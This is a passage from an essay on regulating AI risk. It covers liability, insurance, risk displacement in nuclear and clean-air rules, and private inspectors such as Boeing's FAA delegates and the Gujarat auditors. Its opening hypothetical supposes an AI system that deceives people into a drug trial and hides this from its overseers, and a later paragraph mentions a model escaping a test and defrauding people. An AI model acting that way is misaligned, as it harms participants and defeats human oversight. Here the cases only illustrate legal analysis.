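Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when their systems cause smaller accidents, while they still have the money. For example, an AI system might run a drug trial, deceive people into taking part, and hide this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Weil would add this $2 billion to the award as punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

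The amount is right only if such a deployment always leads to a near miss that reaches court. If one in four does, the award would have to be $8 billion, by the same arithmetic that Gillette and Krier applied to victims who never sue. Weil concedes that the method fails if small accidents rarely come before large ones. American law is another obstacle because it usually reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil's award is also 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional.

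The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Weil fairly replies that regulators must make the same estimate before they have seen the system fail. But a regulator can act on its guess by requiring a safety test, whereas the jury would use its guess to set damages in the billions of dollars.

### Shielding developers from misuse claims

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes reducing liability instead. Developers could choose to have a government-licensed private body certify that they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, nobody could sue them over harm customers caused by misusing their models. They would lose this protection if they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and would remain liable if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

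Dean Ball, a policy researcher, sees AI as a foundation for other activities, like electricity or the telephone, and people defrauded over the phone can't sue the telephone company. He also doubts that juries price risk well, since they have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, and he shares Shavell's concern about the cost of lawsuits. These are good reasons to worry about lawsuits over ordinary misuse. The comparison with telephones is weaker for models that can help a novice make a biological weapon, because the developer can build in safeguards and often no one else can.

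Schwartzstein and Shleifer's analysis suggests that such a liability shield works only as well as the body that decides who gets it. Ball's certificate would also cover a whole company, including precautions the certifier had never considered.

An Illinois bill would require less of developers in return for protection from liability. PPC Land reports that Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026 and backed by OpenAI, would protect developers when people use their models to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), a developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Publishing a report is much easier than passing an inspection. The bill would also remove most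 liability at about the level of harm where the Future of Life Institute would make it strictest. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill that would require public safety plans and make developers liable when their models cause children severe emotional distress, injury or death.

### How liability can backfire

A developer may prefer not to know how dangerous its model is. Suppose a chatbot has already done $40 million of harm and will do another $40 million unless someone finds the fault. Victims can prove that the chatbot caused their harm in only one case in ten, so the developer expects to pay $8 million. A $1 million internal study would reveal the fault and prevent the second $40 million of harm. But it would also give the earlier victims evidence, and if they could then prove seven cases in ten, the developer would owe them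 $28 million. The study would save society $39 million but leave the developer $21 million worse off. Punitive damages would add to the developer's loss, because the study would prove that the company knew about the fault.

Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability would not solve this problem. It makes evidence of what caused the harm even more damaging, since the victim needs little else to win. It can also favour riskier releases. A developer can log what customers do when they use a model through its servers. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can run a copy privately, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Under negligence, the developer at least has to worry that a jury will find the release careless.

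The evidence for this effect comes mostly from makers of toxic chemicals and other dangerous products. Frontier developers have continued to publish some unwelcome findings. OpenAI said in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point. But such reports describe what a model might do, and nobody can yet sue over that. A developer has more to lose by reporting an injury. Weil's near-miss damages would make this problem worse, because revealing a $10 million accident could cost the developer another $2 billion.

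Liability can also encourage a developer in financial trouble to take more risk. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has caused an accident and expects to owe $30 billion when the case ends in a few years, which would make its shares worthless. In the meantime, it could rush out a new model that has a 20% chance of earning $40 billion and an 80% chance of earning nothing and doing $20 billion of harm. Society would lose $8 billion on average. But if the gamble succeeds, the owners keep $20 billion after paying for the first accident, and if it fails, they are no worse off. A solvent developer with $100 billion would refuse the same gamble because it would have to pay for the harm.

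Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule reduces this danger somewhat. The developer might still win the first case, so it has something to lose, and new recklessness could turn the jury against it. No frontier developer is known to have gambled this way, and the incentive arises only when a judgment would be large enough to ruin the company. But developers are already racing to build more capable models, so taking more risks in that race would be an obvious gamble for one in trouble.

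### Repairing liability by statute

Legislatures could change some of these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit should pay extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose the harm, or if it did not hire independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had hired no outside investigators, or if it had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster.

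The extra damages might make the study in the example worthwhile. But a court can impose them only after someone has sued and won, so a developer that successfully hides a harm never pays them. They also don't further deter a company that is already bankrupt. Personal liability is more promising for the bankruptcy problem, because directors can still lose their own money when the company has none left. Even so, a director can't pay for a $200 billion disaster, and companies usually insure their directors against lawsuits.

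Ramakrishnan concludes that no such change would be enough, and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks under independent supervision. In 2024 he had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. He changed his mind because dangerous capabilities are now emerging. Van der Merwe and colleagues had already favoured regulation over tort law if lawmakers had to choose, with tort law used until regulation was in place.

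### Can insurers do the checking?

Weil would also put a price on risk before any accident by requiring developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer or its investors to bear a model's risk couldn't release the model.

If the developer in the table had to buy $50 billion of cover at a premium equal to the expected payout, the comprehensive programme would become its cheapest choice. The premium would be $50 million and the total cost $250 million, compared with $250 million and $300 million under the advanced programme. Cover of $16.3 billion, the most that the American nuclear pool could pay, would make the advanced programme the cheapest instead.

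This depends on the insurer being able to tell the programmes apart. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium for all of them, and the developer goes back to the basic one. The developer then has almost no financial reason to prevent the smaller accidents that the policy covers in full. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else bears the loss.

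*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more, make them bear part of each loss, and refuse to cover those without good safety practices. Some have paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. Others have charged too little to win business, accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions, or encouraged customers to hide information. That last practice would add to the secrecy that liability already encourages.

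Trout finds that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but probably won't unless governments intervene. The case is strongest for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers don't punish a company for those as they do for a faulty product, and overconfident founders tend to underestimate them. He recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally, the few major developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer that covered them all. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer just for itself. A broad requirement would do much less if developers could satisfy it with cheap policies for routine risks.

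A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, and its members would have a reason to watch one another. But they would also control the insurer meant to discipline them, and the nuclear pool's history is only weak evidence that owners who share losses police each other. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

The market has so far developed as he would expect. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage from generative AI. Insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering businesses in 2025 for costly mistakes made by their AI tools. The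 Lloyd's policies cover routine errors by AI users, and even $300 million of cover is far too little to change what the developer in the table would do.

### The lawsuits so far

Most lawsuits over injuries by chatbots concern harm that tort law is well suited to handle, because the victims are known, the chat logs record what the model wrote, and the developer can afford to pay. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss the suit. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases. Plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI in California courts on a single day in November 2025.

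These cases also suggest that plaintiffs will look for evidence of carelessness even where the malfunction is obvious. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o a day before a Google launch. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health. It also says Raine was already mentally ill, so his family may find it harder to prove that the chatbot caused his death than that it behaved badly. Settlements would leave these questions open. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, most tort claims settle, so courts make new law slowly.

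State attorneys general can sue even when no single victim has lost enough to justify a lawsuit, which removes part of the barrier to suing that Gillette and Krier described. The Future of Life Institute's bill would let attorneys general seek civil penalties from developers after a catastrophe.

The chatbot lawsuits give developers a good reason to detect users in distress, add parental controls and test longer before a launch. These precautions are fairly cheap, and the harms occur often enough for a company to expect more claims. The lawsuits give developers much less reason to stop criminals from using AI to steal passwords, because the victims may never learn that AI was involved. They also don't help with election interference, which injures no one in particular.

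They also give developers little reason to guard against a disaster that would bankrupt them. A company that expects to pay $50 million for every hundred million users will fix its chatbot, but it learns almost nothing from those payments about whether its next model could help someone start an epidemic. The July 2026 hack came closer to the near misses Weil has in mind. But according to Ramakrishnan, tort law offers no redress when a model gets into a database without damaging it, even if the owner has to spend heavily to investigate the intrusion and protect itself. Any damages a court did award would not reflect what a more capable model might have done.

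## How can a safety rule increase total risk?

Liability gives companies little reason to prevent the largest harms, so lawmakers usually try to prevent them with rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. But a rule covers only some activities, and people who have to give up one dangerous activity often take up another. Risk displacement, the movement of risk from a regulated activity to a less regulated one, can cancel part of a rule's benefit or make the rule harmful overall. Huber suspected that screening new products had this effect, but he had little data. Economists have since measured several cases, most thoroughly Germany's closure of its nuclear plants.

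### Coal in place of reactors

In early 2011, Germany's 17 reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity. An earlier government had agreed to close them all by 2022, but Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had postponed the last closures into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident, about 250,000 people joined street protests, and Merkel returned to the 2022 deadline. Eight reactors closed permanently that year, and the last three closed in April 2023.

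The effects of Germany's nuclear closures are hard to isolate because fuel prices, demand and the supply of wind and solar power were changing at the same time. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha addressed this by training a machine-learning program on hourly records of German power plants. The program predicted each plant's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits, as Deschenes explains in *Out of phase* (2022). The researchers then compared its predictions for two scenarios, one with the reactors closed and one with them still running. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost power, and the effect lasted until at least 2019, when the data end. The estimated cost to society is €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

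An earlier draft, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2020), put the cost at $12 billion a year, with over 70% of it due to deaths. The often-quoted toll of 1,100 deaths a year, reported by the environmental news site Grist, comes from the working-paper stage. Together these figures imply a value of about $7.6 million per life. At the same value and share, the published cost range would mean roughly 300 to 800 deaths a year, though part of the change in the cost estimate may come from valuing lives differently.

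Other estimates of the toll vary more widely. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* finds 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tons of avoidable greenhouse gases. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by a campaign group that favours nuclear power, gives 24,000 deaths and 950 million tons up to March 2026. Both imply a similar death rate from the pollution, about 25 deaths per million tons. Their totals differ mainly because they use different estimates of how much fossil fuel the reactors would have replaced.

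Defenders of the phase-out answer that renewables replaced the reactors, and wind, water and solar power did grow by more than enough to cover the lost output. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) points out that Germany cut emissions most in electricity, the sector where it was giving up nuclear power. But wind power that replaces a reactor's output can't also replace a coal plant's. According to Grist, the researchers estimated that with the same renewables and all its reactors, Germany would have burned a third less coal and a quarter less gas for electricity.

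That comparison assumes Germany would have built the same renewables without the phase-out. If closing the reactors persuaded voters and investors to back more wind and solar plants, the phase-out should be credited with the coal those extra plants displaced. Deschenes says the main result holds after accounting for the faster investment in renewables.

Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025) make the most serious challenge in *Nuclear phase-out*. They compared Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels up to 2023 with those of a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries with nuclear power, chosen to match Germany's record before the phase-out as closely as possible. For about six years, Germany emitted more than its synthetic counterpart. The gap then narrowed and had vanished by 2023, which they attribute mainly to faster growth in renewables. Renuart and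 Li, who used the same method on data up to 2019, had found a lasting effect, but they counted all carbon dioxide, including emissions from industrial processes such as cement production.

The method assumes that the phase-out did not affect the comparison countries. But Germany's extra imports came from its neighbours, and some of their plants probably burned more fuel as a result, which would make the gap look too small. The study also measures carbon dioxide, not deaths, and later convergence does not undo the deaths coal smoke had already caused.

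At €3 billion a year, the low end of the range, closing the ten reactors that had shut by 2017 cost about €300 million per reactor per year. If a severe accident did €100 billion of damage, preventing accidents would justify that cost only if each reactor had about a 1-in-330 chance of one every year. That is about thirty times the actual worldwide rate so far, so the closures would be worth their cost only to people who weigh catastrophic damage about thirty times as heavily as ordinary damage. This calculation omits the cost of storing the extra waste the reactors would have produced had they stayed open, but Jarvis and colleagues included waste in their draft and still found the benefits of closure far smaller than the costs.

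Mark Delucchi, a research scientist at Berkeley, told Grist that everyone already knew coal was probably worse than nuclear power, and that the important question is how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. That is a fair criticism of the study as a guide to energy policy. But 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey, and Jarvis replied that the public debate had been about prices and carbon, with air pollution an afterthought.

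### Colder homes in Japan

Japan stopped all its reactors within fourteen months of Fukushima and ran at most two of them at a time until 2015. The trade ministry estimated that replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels cost about ¥3.6 trillion extra in fiscal 2013. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied how the higher electricity bills affected people's health.

Each region had its own power company, and some had relied on reactors much more than others, so prices rose by different amounts, up to 38%. The three economists found that people in 21 large cities used less electricity when it became more expensive, and that more of them then died in very cold weather. Their 2019 working paper estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in these cities, which had 28% of the country's population. If the effect was the same in the rest of the country, the total would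 be about 4,600.

The working paper also said that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. It cited an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and none yet traced directly to radiation. The summary of the 2021 version in the *Journal of Health Economics* keeps the cold-weather finding but drops this comparison. That comparison is the wrong way to judge the shutdown, because closing reactors in 2012 could not undo an accident in 2011. The benefit to weigh against the cold-weather deaths is the reduced risk of another accident. That risk was probably higher than usual until Japan had fixed the weaknesses that Fukushima exposed.

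The other difficulty is that prices weren't the only reason people used less power, since the government also ran large campaigns urging them to save electricity. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns led people to use less air conditioning, which increased deaths on very hot days by an estimated several thousand a year. This makes it harder to say how much of the harm came from prices, though it supports the view that cutting electricity use can kill. Neither study includes deaths from the extra smoke of fossil-fuel plants, which were the main harm in Germany.

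### Old plants kept running

A strict rule for new equipment can also keep old equipment in use. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set emission standards for new power plants and largely left existing ones to the states. Later rules in effect made new coal plants install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the smoke. An old plant kept its exemption unless its owner made a major modification. Congress expected the old plants to retire eventually, but the exemption gave their owners a reason to keep running them.

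Suppose an old plant costs $30 to run for each unit of power, and the cost rises by $1 a year as the plant ages. A new plant costs $36 per unit, including construction, so the owner replaces the old one after six years. If the new plant must have a scrubber that adds $8, the owner waits fourteen years. Say the old plant emits 10 tons a year, a new one without a scrubber 5, and a new one with a scrubber 1:

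| Years from now | Total emissions without the standard | Total emissions with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 tons | 60 tons |
| 14 | 100 tons | 140 tons |
| 24 | 150 tons | 150 tons |
| 40 | 230 tons | 166 tons |

The standard makes the air dirtier for years before making it cleaner, and whether the standard is worth having depends on how long the delay lasts.

Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue measured the delay in 1993, using records of 44 private utilities from 1969 to 1983. They concluded that the stricter treatment of new plants had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by just over three years, or about a quarter. If a fleet stays the same size and every plant retires at the same age, the average age is half the retirement age, so this increase would mean running each plant six or seven years longer. This estimate is rough because the real fleet was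 growing.

They did not find that the ageing had significantly increased total emissions, although Michael Maloney and Gordon Brady had concluded in 1988 that it had. Later studies have also found clearer evidence of effects on investment than on pollution. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found some evidence that owners of exempt coal plants spent less on them when they feared losing the exemption, but no clear change in emissions. John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone studied factories in New York State and found that the rules discouraged owners from modifying old plants but did little to hasten their closure. It is therefore fairly well established that the rules delayed replacement, but not that the delay increased total pollution.

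If old coal plants stay open longer, the delay harms people who live nearby. *The impact of PM2.5 on mortality in older adults* compares changes in deaths where American coal plants retired with changes elsewhere. Retirement reduced fine particles in the air and cut mortality in the older population by 3.6%, mainly among people over 75. The estimate covers retirements whatever their cause, so it shows the harm from a delay but not how much delay the exemption caused.

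Congress partly fixed the problem in 1990 with a programme that capped the combined sulfur emissions of old and new plants and let owners trade permits. Old plants then needed a permit for every ton of sulfur they emitted, as new plants did.

### Limits too strict to finish

In a third kind of failure, an agency spends so long on a few strict rules that most hazards get none. The political scientist John Mendeloff studied this problem in *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation: How Overregulation Causes Underregulation at OSHA* (1988). OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, adopted exposure limits for about 400 substances from existing lists in 1971, its first year. Over the next decade and a half, it wrote new rules for only about two dozen substances, fourteen of them in one batch.

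In Mendeloff's account, the law required the agency to set limits on toxic substances as strict as was feasible. Strict limits were expensive, so companies fought them, and the agency needed years to gather evidence that would hold up in court. He wanted it to set milder limits for many more substances. Suppose that each substance kills 100 workers a year, and that the staff can write either one strict rule that prevents 90% of the deaths from one substance or five milder rules that each prevent 60% of the deaths from a different substance. The five milder rules would save 300 lives a year, compared with 90 for the strict rule.

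The agency tried something close to this in 1989, a year after the book came out. A single rule lowered 212 limits and added 164, mostly from lists that professional hygienists had already drawn up. The agency expected the rule to prevent about 700 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year, at a cost of $788 million. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule because the agency had not shown for each substance that the risk was significant and the limit feasible. Most of the limits returned to their 1971 levels, and many remain there.

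That history supports Mendeloff's view of the harm delay does more than his view of what causes it. The 1989 limits were fairly mild but still failed because the law required separate proof for each one. Both the unions and industry had sued. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the agency's standards had taken more than seven years on average, and it blamed procedures, shifting priorities and the level of proof that courts expect. Milder limits would probably provoke fewer lawsuits, but an agency would still be slow if it had to prove everything from the beginning. Nobody has measured how many lives milder limits would have saved.

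### The argument over precaution

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that a society should guard against a serious possible harm before there is scientific proof of it. The modest version in the 1992 Rio Declaration only rules out using a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid a risky activity until whoever wants to do it has shown that it is safe.

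Cass Sunstein, a law professor, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. Germany could have invoked it to close its reactors, because they might melt down, and also to keep them open, because coal smoke kills. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle gives guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others. They remember vivid accidents, mind losses more than missed gains, and tend to trust whatever seems natural. His argument is a strong objection to a rule that forbids any activity that might cause serious harm. It has little force against the Rio version, which already requires that protection be worth its cost. Sunstein himself favours extra precaution against catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

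The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had made a broader case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought societies become safe mostly by trying things, making mistakes and recovering from them, so a ban on any trial that might go wrong also prevents the learning that would make later trials safer. He added that richer people are healthier, so an expensive rule can cause deaths just by making people poorer. Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi later estimated that every $15 million of regulatory cost leads to about one death. At that rate, a rule that cost $100 million for each death it prevented would cause six or seven others.

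This last argument is weaker than the evidence from Germany and Japan. Sick people earn less, and this effect is hard to separate from the effect of income on health. Money spent on compliance also becomes somebody else's wages. Wildavsky's point about learning is stronger, but it applies only where mistakes are small enough to recover from.

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, in *Risk versus Risk* (1995), turned such complaints into a method. They asked regulators to look for the new risks that a rule creates as carefully as for the old risk it removes, and sorted the new risks by who suffers and how:

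| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Offset: a ban on one carcinogenic sweetener moves its users to another | Substitution: a city stops chlorinating its water to prevent cancer, and residents catch cholera |
| Different people | Transfer: a taller chimney sends a town's smoke to people further downwind | Transformation: a reactor closes to prevent an accident nearby, and coal smoke harms people elsewhere |

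The distinction matters because comparing death totals is a much weaker basis for a decision when the victims change. A regulator who moves a cancer risk from one product to another can ask which is safer for the user, but one who closes a reactor must also justify the decision to the people downwind of the coal plant. Graham and Wiener hoped that regulators would often find a third option that reduces both risks, such as keeping the chlorine and removing its most harmful by-products.

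### Side effects that help

Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz replied in 2002 that analysts of this kind search hard for the harmful side effects of rules and neglect the beneficial ones. They saw no general reason to expect more harmful side effects than beneficial ones. For example, cutting one pollutant often means burning less fuel, which cuts other pollutants too. In 1999 a federal appeals court required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider whether ozone protects people by blocking ultraviolet light when it set limits on ozone in smog. Rascoff and Revesz wanted officials to look equally hard for beneficial side effects.

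Whether a regulator counts a rule's side effects can determine whether the rule appears justified. In 2011 the EPA estimated that limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits from lower mercury that it could put a price on were only $4 million to $6 million. But the same equipment would also remove fine particles, which brought the total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. In 2020 the agency gave this side effect little weight and withdrew its finding that the rule was justified. It restored the finding in 2023.

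A rule aimed directly at particles might have achieved the same result at lower cost, which is a good reason to consider one. But if nobody is going to pass such a rule, the lives saved should still be counted. The same standard should apply to the German case. If the closures did speed up the building of wind farms, the resulting cleaner air should count as a benefit, along with the reduced risk of an accident.

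### Testing a claim that a rule will backfire

Anyone who says that a safety rule will increase total risk should name the substitute, show how many users will move to it, and compare the two risks for the same amount of benefit, such as the same journey or the same unit of electricity. Let a be the present risk of the regulated activity, b the risk of the substitute, g the reduction in risk for people who stay, and f the share of users who switch. Total risk rises if

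f × (b − a) > (1 − f) × g

The US dispute over child seats on aircraft is an example. Children under two may fly on a parent's lap, and a rule requiring a separate seat would protect them in a crash. It would also make some parents buy another ticket, and a few would drive instead. If driving were 20 times as dangerous as flying the same route, and the seats removed all the danger of flying, the gain would disappear once 5% of families switched. In 2003, Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman estimated that the seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year, and that the rule would do more harm than good if more than about 5% to 10% of families drove instead. The Federal Aviation Administration gave this as a reason for not requiring the seats. Accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, who wanted the rule, doubted that so many families would switch.

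In the German case, by contrast, the answer hardly depends on how much of the lost nuclear power was replaced by coal. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that European coal power kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour and nuclear power kills fewer than 0.1. Deaths would rise if coal replaced as little as one unit in 250 of the lost nuclear power. Even if disasters made nuclear power ten times as deadly, one unit in 25 would be enough.

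The size of the harm can depend heavily on the substitute. When the San Onofre nuclear plant in California stopped in 2012, gas plants in the state made up most of the difference. Davis and Hausman, as summarised by Loiacono and colleagues, estimated that this added about 9 million tons of carbon dioxide in the first year, and that those emissions cost $316 million. Gas produces far less deadly smoke than coal, so using the German death toll to argue against the California closure would have been badly wrong. A company that warns that a rule will drive its AI research abroad should likewise give lawmakers an estimate of how much would move and how much more dangerous it would be there.

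## Can private inspectors make up for a state's lack of expertise?

An agency often lacks the expertise to check what a company tells it about risk. The company designed the product, holds the test results and can usually pay engineers more than the government does. Governments therefore leave much of the checking to private inspectors whom the company hires, or even to the company's own employees. These people may know enough to find a fault, but they can lose a client or a promotion by reporting it.

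### Boeing employees as government inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers, and the agency has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the work. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the FAA would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

Under an older system, the FAA chose the Boeing engineers who checked designs on its behalf, and they reported to FAA engineers. In 2009 Boeing joined a programme that let the company choose these engineers and had them report to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the programme, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the new 737 MAX.

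The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which could make its nose pitch up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed. Much the same happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

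The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists conflicted representation among the five main causes the committee identified. Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA did not always tell it what they knew. In a 2012 simulator session, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but nobody told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who answered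 said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation worked and should continue. The concealment is less in doubt, since Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

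The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed regulatory capture, but it described two different failures. The FAA approved MCAS partly because key officials did not know that Boeing had made it more powerful during testing. In a dispute over the same plane's rudder cables, FAA specialists warned that debris from a burst engine could cut the cables, but their managers sided with Boeing. The scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in 2013 that a bad decision does not prove capture unless the industry pushed the regulator away from the public interest. By that test, the rudder cable dispute is better evidence of capture than the approval of MCAS. Hiring more engineers would help an agency that doesn't know about a fault, but it would do little if managers overrule the engineers they already have.

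Congress responded to both failures in December 2020. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and to give these employees direct contact with FAA engineers. Managers who interfere with these employees face fines. Manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems, and the FAA must check assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates work that depends on those assumptions.

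Boeing still employs and pays the people who check its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. An expert panel set up under a 2020 law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made it harder to interfere with these employees' work, but that managers could still retaliate against them through salaries and furlough rankings.

### Nuclear owners who inspect one another

In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the owners of American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. Its inspection teams combine its own staff with engineers on loan from other plants, so the inspectors know the technology as well as the people they inspect do. A team visits each plant about every two years and grades it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives hear them at a private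 annual meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why reactor owners invited rivals to look for their mistakes, which companies do not usually do. The public could not tell a careful owner from a careless one, so another meltdown anywhere might have closed the whole industry. Most owners were also regional monopolies, so they could share their methods without losing customers to one another.

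The safety record improved greatly. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its rules at the same time and operators were gaining experience, so nobody can say how much.

Peer pressure was also weak without the regulator behind it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its managers changed little. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Even expert inspectors can miss a fault. Both INPO and the commission missed the acid eating through the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found a football-sized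 hole in 2002.

Copying INPO in a competitive industry has proved difficult. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group. But the industry set up its safety centre within the institute. AI developers compete for customers, so they resemble oil companies more than the old electric utilities. A disaster at one developer might hurt them all, but it might also send that developer's customers to its rivals.

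### A trial with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on private inspectors comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor measures the factory's emissions on three visits and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since an auditor could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

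Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants, most of them textile factories, and put about half into the new system at random. They changed four things for these plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed ₹45,000, enough to cover the cost of the work. Plants under the usual system paid about ₹24,000, which was often less than the tests cost.
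- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned ₹52,500 per audit and the least accurate quarter ₹35,000.

Under the usual system, many of the auditors' reports were false. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but when the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

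The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. The improvement probably came from the incentives. It did not come just from hiring better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in waste water. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants and drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because nearly all the reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's focus on extreme violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where emissions were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they were less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports therefore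 gave the worst polluters much more to fear than other plants.

The researchers tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant. They could not test the four changes separately, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. Gujarat was convinced enough to begin assigning auditors at random in 2015.

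### Who chooses, pays, rechecks and revokes

The three cases differ in who controls the inspector:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who rechecks | Who can remove the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
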